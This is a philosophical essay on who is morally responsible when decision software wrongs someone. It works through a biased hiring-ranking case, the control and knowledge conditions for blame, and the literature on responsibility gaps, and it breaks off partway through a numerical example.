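# Moral responsibility for algorithm-assisted decisions, and what it takes to be a moral agent

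## What it means to be responsible and to be a moral agent

A person is morally responsible for something she did if her relation to it makes it fitting for others to blame or praise her. Philosophers have long studied this relation as part of the problem of free will, asking whether anyone can deserve punishment if earlier causes fix everything people do. Over the past two decades, a more practical problem has also emerged. Employers, banks, courts, hospitals and benefits offices now use software that scores people and recommends what to do about them, and an employee often signs off on the recommendation. If the decision wrongs someone, the signature shows who approved it, but whether that employee is to blame depends on what "responsible" means and what kind of being can be responsible for anything.

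### The case of Herbert and April

A hiring case from the philosophical literature on decision software involves Herbert, a personnel manager whose company wants to fill an important management post. April, a Black woman, applies. Herbert used to make such choices competently on his own, but the company now also gives him a recommendation system, which is software that proposes decisions for a person to accept or reject. The system ranks April low, and Herbert turns her down because of the ranking.

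A bias in the system against Black female applicants lowered April's rank. Such a bias can arise without race or sex as an input, since a combination of college, hobbies and postcode can stand in for both. Herbert sees the ranking without any explanation, and he has good grounds for trusting it because a reputable watchdog has accredited the system as reliable. He knows that he is rejecting April, but not that he is treating her unfairly.

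In one variation of the case, there is no software, and Herbert rejects April because she is Black and a woman. Almost everyone would readily blame him, and April could sue him. In another, Herbert reads the applications before he sees the software's ranking and puts April in his top three. She has more relevant experience than most applicants, excellent grades from Yale, a useful foreign language and a period of work abroad. The software ranks her in the top ten but not the top three. Herbert's reasons are good but not conclusive, and he cannot tell whether the software detected a pattern he missed or made an error.

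### Causes, roles, liability and blame

Herbert is plainly responsible for April's rejection in some sense, but the word covers several relations that have little to do with one another.

Being causally responsible for something just means having brought it about. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* gives the example of someone who flips a switch and sets off an explosion she had no reason to expect. She caused the explosion, but that doesn't settle whether she is to blame for it.

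Role responsibility consists of the duties that come with a position. A lifeguard is responsible for the swimmers on her beach, even on a day when nobody gets into difficulty. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls such duties prospective responsibility and distinguishes them from retrospective responsibility, which involves judging someone for what she has already done. A politician who says that a rich country "has a moral responsibility" to help a poorer one is also talking about a duty.

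A person or company is liable when a law or rule requires them to pay, compensate someone or bear a sanction. They can be liable without being at fault. Under a strict liability rule, for example, the registered keeper of a car may have to pay for the damage it does, however careful she has been.

Moral responsibility concerns blame and praise. In *Freedom and Resentment*, the philosopher P. F. Strawson (1962) compared a person who treads on someone's hand by accident, while trying to help, with one who does it out of contempt. The pain may be the same, but the injured person will ordinarily resent the contemptuous act far more, because she resents the attitude it shows towards her.

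In the main story, Herbert is one of the causes of April's rejection, his job was to choose well among the applicants, and a court might make his company pay. Even if all of this is true, April might still have no good reason to blame him.

### Attributability, answerability and accountability

Moral responsibility may come in more than one kind. In a 1996 paper, Gary Watson distinguished two "faces" of it, which he called attributability and accountability. As Levy summarizes the distinction in *The Good, the Bad and the Blameworthy*, an action is attributable to someone if it shows what kind of person she is and what she values, while she is accountable for it if others can fairly impose sanctions on her because of it.

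Watson was replying to Susan Wolf, who thought that merely tracing a bad act to a person's "real self" was a superficial judgement, particularly if a traumatic childhood had formed that self. Watson disagreed because conduct that flows from someone's values shows others where she stands morally, which matters a good deal to anyone who has to live with her. He agreed, however, that holding her accountable goes further, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains. It involves demanding certain conduct of her and treating her adversely if she fails, so those who hold her accountable have to consider whether the demand is fair. If a man's upbringing made it overwhelmingly hard for him to learn respect for others, he may act cruelly from values that are his own, and it may be unfair to blame him fully even though the cruelty is attributable to him.

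David Shoemaker added a third kind of responsibility, answerability, between Watson's two. In *Attributability, Answerability, and Accountability* (2011), he argued that a complete theory needs all three conceptions, and he based his book *Responsibility from the Margins* (2015) on them. According to a review of the book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, attributability concerns a person's character, answerability her judgement, and accountability her regard for others. Someone may have the capacity for one of these but not another, and so may be responsible in only one sense. Shoemaker also associates answerability with regret and pride, and accountability with anger and gratitude.

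The three conceptions lead to different questions about Herbert. To decide whether the discrimination is attributable to him, one would ask whether rejecting April on these grounds expresses his character or values. It obviously does if he is prejudiced. If he merely follows the ranking, one would have to look at something else, such as his readiness to rely on accredited software. To decide whether he is answerable, one would ask him for his reasons. The second Herbert can say why he rejected April (the system ranked her low, and he had grounds to trust it), but not why she ranked low. Accountability depends on whether April's resentment towards him would be fitting, and whether she could justly expect him to own up to a wrong, apologise and make amends.

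Angela Smith (2012) rejects the threefold division in *Attributability, Answerability, and Accountability*, a reply to Shoemaker under the same title. She argues that answerability is the only kind of moral responsibility. On her view, a person is responsible for whatever others could intelligibly ask her to justify. This includes her intentional actions and most of her beliefs, emotions and careless omissions, because these reflect what she counts as a reason. It excludes her height and heartbeat, which others could intelligibly ask her to explain but not to justify. Accountability, for Smith, is answerability in cases where the agent has broken an obligation to someone.

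Part of the dispute is about cases like that of a mother who still cares for her son, a serial killer, although she judges him worthless. Shoemaker thinks her care reveals who she is but does not rest on any reason she could offer, so it is attributable to her but she is not answerable for it. Smith replies that the care probably does rest on reasons, found in the history the mother shares with her son, but concedes that she sees no rational way to settle the disagreement. Shoemaker (2020), in *Responsibility*, counted theories with one, two and three kinds of responsibility, and complained that the field lacks even an agreed way of sorting them. "Attributable", "answerable" and "accountable" are useful labels whichever side is right. Here, "morally responsible" without qualification means accountable.

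### Control and knowledge

Philosophers usually place at least two conditions on moral responsibility. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012) lists three points on which most analyses agree: the person had some causal influence on the outcome, she was able to consider the likely consequences, and she chose freely. The control condition combines influence with free choice, and requires that the person had suitable control over what she did. A person pushed into a shop window does not meet it.

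Philosophers have long disagreed about what makes control "suitable". On one view, control requires the ability to do otherwise. Harry Frankfurt challenged this in 1969 with a story in which Black wants Jones to perform a certain action and can interfere with his deliberation to make sure that he does. Jones decides on the action by himself, so Black never steps in. Jones could not have done otherwise, yet he seems responsible. John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza concluded that what matters is "guidance control", which a person has when the process that actually leads to her action is her own and is responsive to reasons. If control requires alternatives, the question is whether Herbert could have kept April on the list, whereas for Fischer and Ravizza it is how he came to drop her and whether a good reason to keep her would have made any difference to him.

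The epistemic condition requires that a responsible person knew, or was in a position to know, what she was doing under the morally relevant description. The same action can be described in many ways. Suppose a woman flicks a switch to light her room and, because of faulty wiring, electrocutes her neighbour. "Flicking the switch", "turning on the light" and "electrocuting the neighbour" all describe the same action. She could not have known that she was electrocuting her neighbour, so she is not directly responsible for the electrocution, though she may well be responsible for flicking the switch. Herbert's action also has at least two descriptions, "rejecting April" and "discriminating against April", and the second is the morally relevant one.

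A person is directly responsible for an action only if she meets both conditions when she performs it. Indirect responsibility derives from an earlier fault. A driver too drunk to steer has no control at the moment of the crash, but he is responsible for it because he had control over his drinking. Ignorance can also result from an earlier fault. If the vendor had written to warn Herbert that the system misjudged Black women's applications, and he had deleted the message unread, he would have known no more when he rejected April than he does in the original story. But his ignorance would have been his own fault, so April could blame him. In the original story, his ignorance is not his fault, because the accreditation gives him good reason to think the system is sound. The developers, the accreditors and the executive who bought the software did not decide on April's application, so any responsibility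 they have for her rejection is indirect and derives from a fault in how they built, tested or chose the system.

### Excuse and exemption

Suppose a man serves cake to a guest with a nut allergy after the baker assures him that it contains no nuts. The baker was wrong, and the guest falls ill. Now suppose instead that an infant pushes a piece of nut cake into the guest's mouth, with the same result. Nobody should blame the man or the infant, but for different reasons.

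Strawson sorted the pleas people make on such occasions into two groups. "He didn't know", "He was pushed" and "They left him no alternative" leave the agent's standing intact and suggest only that this injury was compatible with his having all the goodwill that others demand of him. "He's only a child" is a plea about the agent himself and suggests that the ordinary demand for goodwill does not apply to him. In Watson's later terms, the man with the cake has an excuse and the infant has an exemption. An excuse is a fact about the situation that removes blame from a moral agent, while an exemption is a fact about a being's capacities that places it outside blame, in general or in some domain.

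The guest may expect the host to be sorry, to call a doctor and to complain to the baker, and if he serves the same cake again next week she will resent it. With the infant, it is sensible to move the cake. Strawson called the attitude that suits such cases the "objective attitude", in which one sees someone as a candidate for training, treatment or management. It can include pity, fear and even some kinds of love, but not resentment, gratitude or forgiveness. Strawson admitted that his dichotomies were crude. He grouped "He's only a child" with pleas such as "He wasn't himself" and "He has been under very great strain recently", which weaken or remove resentment over what someone did under abnormal stress. He also remarked that people can take the objective attitude towards normal adults, for example to escape the strains of involvement.

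Herbert is a competent adult with no serious psychological impairment. If anything spares him blame for what happened to April, it is an excuse.

### Moral agents and moral patients

Only a moral agent can have an excuse. A moral agent is a being that can act for moral reasons and that others can hold to moral demands, though accounts differ on what this requires. Being a moral agent is different from being responsible for a particular thing. The host with the cake, for example, is a moral agent but is not to blame for his guest's illness. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes "responsible agency", the condition of a normal moral agent, from responsibility for past actions.

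A moral patient is a being that others can wrong, whether or not it can do wrong itself. Some writers use the word more loosely. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's discussion of computing, it covers any person, group or thing that an action affects, so if a man blows up a bridge, the bridge is a patient. In the narrower sense, the people on the bridge are patients but the bridge is not.

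Most adults, including Herbert and April, are both agents and patients. An infant is a patient but not an agent. Someone who neglects an infant wrongs it, but the infant does its parents no wrong by keeping them awake all night. It is harder to say whether anything can be an agent without being a patient. A company that breaks its promises but has no feelings anyone could hurt might be an example, if it is an agent at all.

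### Where the person stands in the decision

Organisations give people different roles in decisions that involve software, and a job title seldom shows which role someone has. In the loosest arrangement, a person decides with advice, forming her own view of the case and treating the software's output as one source among others. American judges who consult risk scores before deciding on parole or a sentence are formally in this position, although a 2016 investigation of one such tool indicated that the judges did not fully understand how it produced its scores. Herbert is also in this position if he reads April's file as well as her rank.

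In a second arrangement, the software proposes each decision and a person must approve it before it takes effect. She starts from the proposal and may see little else. Herbert would be in this position if a finished list of rejections appeared on his screen each morning and he had to confirm every line. A reviewer is anyone who receives an algorithm's recommendation and makes or approves the final decision. Engineers and lawyers often call this person the "human in the loop".

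A person who only monitors is "on the loop". The software's decisions take effect unless she intervenes, as with an armed drone that selects its own targets while an operator watches and can call off the strike. She may have only seconds to intervene. If Herbert were only monitoring, he would learn of April's rejection from a log, perhaps after the letter had gone out, and he could stop it only if he noticed something wrong.

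If the company removes even the monitor, the process is fully automated and no person decides on April's application. Philosophers who write about such systems worry about a responsibility gap, where a harm seems to call for blame but April could not justly blame anyone.

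## The argument that automated decisions leave no one responsible

The term "responsibility gap" comes from an article that Andreas Matthias, who worked at the University of Kassel's computing centre, published in 2004. Matthias, in *The responsibility gap*, argued that machines that go on learning while they work will cause harm for which nobody deserves blame, because nobody has enough control over them. His argument runs roughly as follows:

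1. A person is responsible for an outcome only if she had suitable control over it, which includes knowing the relevant facts and choosing freely among alternatives.
2. The operator of a machine has such control only as far as the machine behaves predictably.
3. A learning machine changes its own rules while it operates, so nobody can predict what it will do in a particular situation.
4. Therefore neither the operator nor the manufacturer has enough control to be responsible for what it does.

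Matthias mostly discussed moral responsibility and legal liability together, but the argument can apply only to blame and fault-based legal liability. Under strict liability, the manufacturer could have to pay however little control it had.

### Candles, elevators and learning machines

Matthias thought that an ordinary machine's operating manual transfers control from the manufacturer to the operator, because it tells her what the machine will do if she uses it properly. Even a candle has an unwritten manual. If a man burns his house down with a candle, he is responsible, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is, since nobody expects candles to explode. Sometimes no one is responsible. If a NASA technician is steering a vehicle on Mars by radio, with signals that take 20 minutes to arrive, and it falls into a hole during a sandstorm, society absorbs the loss.

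Matthias feared that learning machines would make such cases common. One of his examples is an office tower's elevator system, which adapts to the traffic in the building. One day it leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses a meeting at great cost. The manufacturer can point out that the elevator has changed its own settings since it went into service. Even a mathematical proof that waiting times will approach the optimum in the long run wouldn't rule out a half-hour wait on a particular day. The system learns by trial and error, so it has to make errors to improve.

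Programmers have less control over some kinds of program than others. In a conventional program, someone wrote every line and can find and fix the faulty one if something goes wrong. A neural network stores what it has learned in a large table of numerical weights that nobody can interpret directly, so its designer has to run test cases and check the outputs. If the network keeps learning after delivery, the results of those tests go out of date.

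Herbert's system may be easier to check than the elevator. Suppose it learned from past appointments and then stopped learning. The vendor could not find a bias by reading the weights, but it could compare how the system ranks equally qualified applicants of different races and sexes. Any bias it found would still be there later, because the system doesn't change its own rules. A vendor that doesn't know about the bias may not have looked for it.

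### The human verifier in a footnote

Matthias also discussed a program that learned to identify lung cancer cells in microscope images of biopsies. Its designers accepted more false alarms so that it would very rarely miss a cancer. A false alarm can cause a healthy patient great expense and distress. According to Matthias, the programmer is not to blame for it, because he did the best he could by choosing the less dangerous kind of error. This defence differs from the elevator manufacturer's because it rests on a sensible choice about a machine with known limitations, and it would hold even if the machine had never changed its own rules.

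In a footnote, Matthias considered having a human expert check every diagnosis and take responsibility for it. He called this the "trivial solution" and rejected it because the machine was meant for places without an experienced pathologist, such as poor rural areas. He added that if an expert could be present wherever the machine was used, nobody would need the machine.

This reason does not apply to a hospital that uses a classifier alongside its own pathologists, or to a company like Herbert's. Herbert chose managers competently before the company adopted the software, and the company kept him on to make the final decision. Organisations often want both the software and the expert, because the software saves time or detects things the expert overlooks.

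Matthias gave two further reasons why people cannot always supervise machines. Some machines, such as the controller of 16 elevators in a 90-floor building, work too fast. This doesn't apply to Herbert, who has time to read April's file. Other machines, such as radar-based flight control, have better information than their supervisors. This may well be true of Herbert's software, but whether it leaves him too ignorant to be responsible is a question about the epistemic condition.

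Robert Sparrow applied the argument to autonomous weapons in *Killer Robots* (2007). Suppose such a weapon chooses its own target and kills civilians. Sparrow considered the programmer, the commander who deployed the weapon and the machine itself, and concluded that none of them could be held responsible. In Oimann and Tollon's summary (*Responsibility Gaps and Technology*, 2025), the machine is competent enough to relieve its developers and commanders of responsibility, but not competent enough to bear it itself. Sparrow thought this gap serious enough to justify banning such weapons.

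An argument by elimination succeeds only if it rules out every candidate. In Sparrow's example, no one reviews the weapon's strikes. If an officer had to approve each one, Sparrow would also have to show that she was not responsible, and saying that the weapon acted on its own would not be enough. In April's case, the candidates include Herbert, the vendor, the accreditors and the executive who bought the system, even if we leave open whether a machine could ever be responsible.

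### Unknown culprits and many hands

April may be unable to find anyone to blame even if somebody is to blame. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025), a chapter in a Cambridge University Press handbook, gives the example of someone who steps in chewing gum. Whoever dropped the gum did wrong but is long gone, whereas in a responsibility gap no such person exists.

The chapter also distinguishes gaps from the "problem of many hands", in which so many people contribute to a harm that it is hard to say who is responsible for what. On 6 March 1987, the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* capsized outside the Belgian port of Zeebrugge, and nearly 200 people died. A crew member had gone to sleep and left the doors open, someone else had failed to check them, and the designers had not put lights in the captain's cabin. Several people were at fault, and it was hard to work out how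 much each was responsible for.

April could be in the same position. Perhaps the vendor skipped a test, the watchdog did not notice, and the executive never asked about discrimination. Several people would then be to blame, though from outside the company it might look to April as if no one were.

When many people contribute to a decision, a real gap in responsibility can still arise if each contribution is so small or so innocent that everyone has a good excuse. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, therefore treat this "problem of many hands" as an older kind of responsibility gap, which bureaucracies and companies caused long before learning machines existed. *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be* (2025) argues that the concept of a responsibility gap is defective and proposes replacing it with two narrower ones,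 "epistemic responsibility gaps" and "control misalignments".

Johannes Himmelreich (2019) defined a responsibility gap more exactly, and Mainz, Munch and Bjerring (2023) adopt his definition in *The value of responsibility gaps in algorithmic decision-making*. It has three conditions: something that can decide and act, but cannot be responsible, performs an action; nobody else is fully responsible for that action; and a normal human being who had done the same thing would have been responsible. The first condition excludes storms and landslides, since they do not decide anything.

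April's low rank could meet this definition. If a human assistant had marked her down because she was a Black woman, he would have been to blame. But Herbert, a normal human being, rejected her, so the definition does not cover her rejection. Anyone who thinks that a reviewed decision leaves a gap must either locate the gap in the recommendation or use the looser definition, on which a gap is any harm that seems to call for blame although no one can justly be blamed for it.

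### Four kinds of gap

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci think Matthias described only one of four problems, the one they call the culpability gap. They illustrate it with a crash involving an automated car. The car's software may have changed with data from other drivers, and the driver, the carmaker, its software suppliers and several public agencies all influenced how the car behaved. Possibly none of them could have foreseen or prevented the crash.

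In a moral accountability gap, people cannot explain to each other why they acted as they did. "Accountability" here means something close to answerability and has little to do with blame. A doctor who relies on an opaque system may be unable to give a patient the reasons for a diagnosis. Herbert has the same difficulty if April asks why she ranked so low.

A public accountability gap arises when public bodies cannot explain their decisions to citizens, for example because analysts at a private software company now hold the real discretion. If Herbert worked for a city council, April's complaint would raise this problem too. The active responsibility gap arises before anyone has suffered harm. Engineers and managers who think only about the technical benefits of a system may not realise they have a duty to prevent it from hurting people, or may lack the ability or motivation to do so.

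These gaps need not occur together. If the executive bought the software without considering discrimination, there was a gap in active responsibility. But he is to blame for that thoughtlessness, so there may be no gap in culpability. A careless vendor could also be to blame for April's low rank without being able to explain it.

### Control before the harm

*Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* rejects the premise that people must keep control over what they set in motion to be responsible for it. Suppose a man with epilepsy has a seizure while driving and seriously injures a cyclist. He could not steer during the seizure, but he is responsible because he knew he might have one, weighed the risk and chose to drive. The chapter applies the same reasoning to a commander who deploys an autonomous weapon and to the occupant of a self-driving car. They can't know when or where an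 accident will happen, but they know, or should know, what sort of accident is possible.

The example shows that a person can be responsible for a harm after losing control, but not that a person can be responsible without ever having had control, since the man controlled whether he got into the car. His responsibility is indirect, like a drunk driver's.

The size of the risk also matters. Every driver knows that cars sometimes kill cyclists, and most who injure one in a pure accident are not to blame. If the man had taken his medication, had gone ten years without a seizure and had his doctor's permission to drive, people would probably see the collision as a tragedy. The chapter moves too quickly from the claim that he foresaw the risk to the conclusion that he is responsible for whatever comes of it. He is responsible only if he should not have taken that risk. Herbert's accreditation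 certificate is like the doctor's permission, and it gives him some protection from blame even if he has read that hiring software can discriminate.

The chapter concludes that lack of control does not necessarily create a responsibility gap, but allows that there may be one where nobody could have foreseen the consequences.

### Negligence and recklessness

Someone is reckless if she knowingly takes an unjustified risk, and negligent if she fails to take the care that a reasonable person would take. According to *In the loop, out of sync*, a 2026 conference abstract, Sebastian Köhler, Neil Roughley and Hanno Sauer argue that these familiar standards cover the vast majority of supposed responsibility gaps. Peter Königs (2022) similarly finds it implausible that a machine's autonomy should excuse a careless or malicious manufacturer, programmer or operator.

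The standards fit Matthias's elevator fairly well. Its manufacturer can predict that a system that learns by trial and error will sometimes leave people waiting, even though it cannot predict which passenger will get stuck on which day. It could easily program a maximum wait or give the building's staff a way to take over, and it was negligent if it did neither. Matthias noted that the manufacturer might be responsible for selling such elevators without proper warnings, but he regarded this as a different point. But the two points are connected, because indirect responsibility allows blame for a careless sale to extend to the harm that made the sale careless.

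In Herbert's case, the vendor was negligent if it never compared its rankings by race and sex, and reckless if it found the disparity and sold the system anyway. Either way, April could blame the vendor without anyone knowing exactly how the software arrived at her rank.

In *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021), Daniel Tigard denies that automated decisions create a gap in responsibility. Mainz and colleagues place him among philosophers who doubt that such gaps are possible, on the grounds that someone always decided to introduce the system. Mainz and colleagues reply that it would then be puzzling that so many people believe gaps exist. That belief is weak evidence that they do, since many people could be making the same mistake. But the decision to introduce the system does not settle the matter either, because it may have been reasonable.

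Marc Champagne, in *"Responsibility" Plus "Gap" Equals "Problem"* (2025), defends the idea of a responsibility gap more directly. Königs wants engineers to do more to foresee and limit harm, but Champagne objects that nobody can foresee and limit what a truly autonomous agent does. Parents are not to blame for what their adult children choose to do, and he thinks even a company run by morally perfect people would have no more control over such a robot's choices after releasing it.

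Champagne, however, uses "autonomous" to mean something like having free will, and he grants that nobody has yet built such a robot. He relies on Matthias's elevator as a real example, but an elevator that adjusts its waiting positions has no free will in any ordinary sense, and neither does ranking software. His reply therefore gives no reason to abandon the negligence standard for the systems that companies actually use. Even for the robots he imagines, one could ask whether it was reckless to release something that nobody could restrain. Champagne himself recommends either not releasing them or requiring beforehand that whoever releases them answer for them.

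### When everyone has been careful

The case for a responsibility gap is strongest when no one has been careless. Suppose that the vendor tests its system on every group of applicants it can think of, the watchdog repeats the tests, and no rival product or human recruiter discriminates less. The system still ranks April lower because of a rare combination of college, hobbies and postcode. The developers made the best system available and, like the programmer of the cancer classifier, did what they could.

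Huzeyfe Demirtas compares developers whose software causes harm despite all reasonable precautions to a soldier who takes similar care but shoots an arrow that kills someone by bad luck. He holds that the soldier is not responsible for the death, and he sees no special problem in the case of software. Frank Hindriks and Herman Veluwenkamp (2023) similarly hold that in such cases either someone is indirectly responsible or no one is to blame for the harm, so there is no responsibility gap.

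Champagne thinks the arrow example begs the question, because Demirtas speaks of software that malfunctions unexpectedly, whereas the worrying kind of machine does harm by making a choice of its own while working as its makers intended. A more important difference is what the victim can complain about. The arrow's victim was unlucky, but April lost a post for reasons connected with her race and sex, and if a prejudiced person had ranked her, she would have had someone to blame.

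But a careful person can also treat someone unjustly without being to blame. A recruiter might mark a written test that experts have approved, and learn years later that its questions disadvantaged Black women. People would say that the applicants suffered an injustice, that nobody was at fault, and that the employer should now put it right. They would hardly say that the test had opened a new kind of gap in morality. Where everyone was careful, the two sides agree that nobody is to blame, and disagree mostly about whether to call this a gap.

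How often such cases occur matters more in practice. Reasonable care depends on what people can check, so a vendor that was excused for a bias because nobody knew how to test for it is no longer excused once a test is available. For the same reason, April should not assume that nobody was at fault just because the system is complicated and has a certificate.

### Answering without being at fault

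Maximilian Kiener claims in *AI and Responsibility* (2024) that too many people, not too few, are responsible for harm from AI, in the sense of being answerable for it. On his view, a person must answer for a harm if she caused it and had a duty to guard against that kind of harm, even if she fulfilled the duty perfectly.

Kiener's model is the philosopher Bernard Williams's example of a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. If the driver shrugged and called it bad luck, people would find him callous. He owes the child's parents an answer about what happened and whether he was careful, though it may be as short as saying that he did his best and failed. Kiener supports this with John Gardner's idea that a reason someone fails to act on becomes a reason to do the next best thing. A parent who cannot take the children to the beach today, for example, should take them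 tomorrow, or at least apologise.

With an automated lorry, many people might have to answer, including the engineers, the testers, the compliance officers and the user. April could likewise question Herbert, the vendor and the watchdog. Shoemaker disagrees, because he thinks that people are answerable only for what reflects their judgement, and the accident does not reflect the driver's judgement. Even if Kiener is right, he has not shown that April has anyone to blame, because he allows that people can avert blame by showing that they took due care. On his view, these people still owe April a conversation, which may matter more to her than how philosophers word their dispute.

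Some of the disagreement may come from different views of what makes people responsible. Oimann and Tollon distinguish two. On the first, facts about a person's control and knowledge make her responsible, and resentment at best tracks these facts. On the second, which they trace to Strawson, responsibility depends on the practice of resenting, thanking and blaming people. They examined seven authors and found none who combined Strawson's view with a belief in responsibility gaps.

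If responsibility depends on how people hold each other responsible, evidence about whom they blame might be relevant. *In the loop, out of sync* describes two experiments in which 780 participants read about a patient who died after a hospital system misjudged how urgently the patient needed care. In the first experiment, participants held the nurse about equally responsible whether she had to authorise the system's decisions or only monitored them. When no person had control after deployment, their ratings of the nurse, the IT staff and the hospital board changed markedly, most of all for the nurse. Their ratings of the system were similar in all conditions.

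In the second experiment, the descriptions also varied in whether the system responded to the right reasons and whether anyone involved understood its abilities and limits. Participants held the IT staff and the board more responsible when the system was badly designed, but the nurse's share of responsibility did not change significantly. So people readily find someone to blame in these cases, and a reviewer is an obvious target even when others designed the system badly. That doesn't show that she deserves the blame. Oimann and Tollon point out that children would not become responsible if most people began to blame them, which is why defenders of Strawson's view usually add that the blame must be fitting.

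### Whether a gap would be bad

Königs accepts that responsibility gaps may sometimes arise but thinks they need not worry anyone much. Champagne considers this incoherent because he thinks a responsibility gap is a problem by definition, just as a calamity must bother someone to be a calamity. But even if he is right about the term, a company cannot tell from the definition whether the problem is serious enough to outweigh the benefits of the software.

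Santoni de Sio and Mecacci give more substantial reasons for concern. If designers, regulators and operators can regularly escape blame, they have less incentive to be careful, and victims are less likely to receive compensation. People who cannot direct their resentment at anyone may feel helpless or look for a scapegoat. Such worries motivate proposals to keep a human in the loop, for which Mainz and colleagues cite Kevin Baum and co-authors (2022). The human reviewer is meant to catch errors, and somebody should then be responsible for those that get through.

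The argument from incentives is strong if automation excuses careless people, but much weaker if Köhler, Roughley, Sauer and Königs are right that a responsibility gap occurs only where everyone took reasonable care. People who want to avoid blame would then still have every reason to be careful, and a legislator who wanted more than reasonable care could impose strict liability. The main danger to incentives is that companies will persuade others that there is a gap when somebody was negligent.

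Justice to the victim is harder to replace. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* suggests that punishment is not the only way to affirm a victim's dignity, since a funeral also affirms the worth of the dead. It adds that a programmer can prevent a repetition by repairing the system, without anyone being punished. April would presumably welcome the repair. But a funeral honours someone who has died, whereas April is alive and would need the company at least to admit that it treated her unfairly, and preferably to give her another chance at the post. The company could do both, and also compensate her, even if no individual were to blame.

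John Danaher, who has argued on both sides, warned in 2016 of a "retribution gap", in which the public wants someone punished for a harm but the law has no suitable person to punish, so people lose trust in the law. In *A way forward for responsibility in the age of AI* (2024), Gogoshin answers with Königs's point that sanctions designed to prevent future harm could satisfy the public's desire for justice without appealing to retribution. She also doubts that the existing system of blame is worth so much protection, since it does harm of its own, and argues that AI does not threaten the goods in it that really matter.

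Danaher later gave a reason to welcome some responsibility gaps. People sometimes face tragic choices, in which they have to sacrifice one serious obligation to another and feel tainted whatever they do. A machine could make such a choice for them and spare them some of the burden. Herbert's choice is not tragic in this sense, because he would like to appoint the best applicant, and treating April fairly is part of doing so.

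Mainz and colleagues' argument does not depend on tragic choices or anyone's distress. They imagine a government deciding whether officials or an AI system should handle applications for financial aid. Both would make the same number and kinds of errors, and some poor applicants would not get money they were owed. But if officials made the decisions, they would also be responsible for wronging those applicants, which is bad for the officials themselves. They may feel guilty or be punished, and their lives may go worse even if nobody ever finds out. A parent who hears that her daughter and another girl are in hospital after a fight will hope that her daughter did not start it, and Mainz and colleagues think she would still have reason to hope so if the truth could never come out.

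In another example, Smith and Jones, two racists in a human resources department, reject Black applicants, one for enjoyment and the other out of habit. The company cannot replace them with better people. Mainz and colleagues think that automating the work would improve Smith and Jones's lives, whether or not they cared, because they would no longer be wrongdoers.

One objection is that automation would also prevent good officials from being responsible for good decisions. Mainz and colleagues reply with an example in which every correct decision counts for +10 and every wrong one for −10. A recruiter who judges two applications correctly scores 20, and so does one who judges three correctly and rejects a fourth out of racial prejudice. Most people would rather be the first recruiter, so avoiding wrongdoing seems to matter more than accumulating correct decisions. Mainz and colleagues conclude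 only that a responsibility gap plausibly has some value, which other considerations may well outweigh.

Their case also depends on officials who would have been at fault for their mistakes. An official who makes an honest mistake that nobody could have avoided is not responsible for wrongdoing, so automation cannot relieve him of that responsibility. Automation does benefit an official who would have been careless or prejudiced, but it leaves the applicant who lost her money with no one to blame. Mainz and colleagues also assume that the software makes exactly as many errors as the officials, which sets aside the fear that its makers would let it make more if nobody could blame them. A company deciding whether to replace Herbert could not take equal error rates for granted.

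## Whether the reviewer knows enough to be responsible

A company that wants someone to be responsible for its hiring decisions could keep Herbert and let him make each one with the software's advice. Baum, Mantel and colleagues (2022), in *From Responsibility to Reason-Giving Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, recommend this for many high-stakes decisions, since a person who sees a recommendation and can reject it is a candidate for direct responsibility. But they argue that this often fails unless Herbert can find out why the system ranked April low, because otherwise he doesn't know enough about his decision to be blameworthy for what was wrong with it.

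### Rejecting April without knowing why

Herbert is directly responsible for discriminating against April only if he is in a position to know that he is doing so. He knows that he is rejecting her and that the system ranked her low, but he does not know what lowered her rank, and nothing on his screen shows it. He is therefore not in a position to know that the rejection is discriminatory, or even unfair, so he fails the epistemic condition for direct responsibility. Baum and colleagues also regard his ignorance as blameless because of the accreditation, so he is not indirectly responsible either. They conclude that he is not responsible for discriminating against April, though he may be responsible for rejecting her.

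A person can be in a position to know something without knowing it. If Herbert's screen had a button marked "reasons" and he never pressed it, he would know no more than he does now, but his ignorance would no longer excuse him. A company can therefore change what Herbert is responsible for by changing what the software shows him.

If the screen showed that April's race and sex had lowered her rank, Herbert would know that following the ranking meant discriminating. More probably it would show that a combination of her college, hobbies and postcode had lowered it. He might notice that the college is historically Black and the neighbourhood mostly Black, or wonder what hobbies have to do with management. He could check whether the system gave similar ranks to applicants with similar records. He might never be certain, but he would be in a position to know that the recommendation may well be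 discriminatory. Baum and colleagues add that this depends on what Herbert already knows. If he has never heard that software can discriminate, a postcode may not make him suspicious, and perhaps whoever failed to prepare him for the job is responsible instead.

### When Herbert and the system disagree

Baum and colleagues think Herbert's position is worse if he has already formed an opinion. In this version of the case, he reads the applications first and puts April in his top three, but the system does not. It may have ranked her lower because of a bug or a bias. Or it may have detected that people with her combination of grades, languages and experience tend to leave quickly for better jobs, which would turn several good reasons for appointing her into a reason not to. Herbert can't weigh his reasons against the system's because he doesn't know what the system's are. Baum and colleagues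 infer that his choice is arbitrary either way.

He then also cannot pursue his own aims. Keeping April on the list may harm the company, and dropping her may wrong her. Even if Herbert wanted to damage the company by appointing someone unsuitable, he would not know which option to take.

Such disagreements might be rare, since a competent manager and a good system will usually favour the same people. Baum and colleagues reply with a dilemma. When Herbert and the system agree, or when his own reasons are conclusive, the recommendation makes no difference, so there is no point in pairing him with the system. The recommendation can improve the decision only when it differs from his view and his reasons are inconclusive. But in those cases, if he has no access to the system's reasons, he no longer knows what he is doing under the relevant descriptions, which undermines the responsibility that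 the company wanted him to bear.

### A thousand decisions

An example with invented numbers shows how much of this is right. Suppose Herbert and the system both judge the same 1,000 cases. Each case has two options, such as keeping an applicant on the list or dropping her, and only one is correct. The system is right in 900 cases and Herbert in 750. Their errors are independent, so Herbert is no more likely to be wrong in the cases the system gets wrong than in the cases it gets right.

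| | System right | System wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Herbert right | 675 | 75 | 750 |
| Herbert wrong | 225 | 25 | 250 |
| Total | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |

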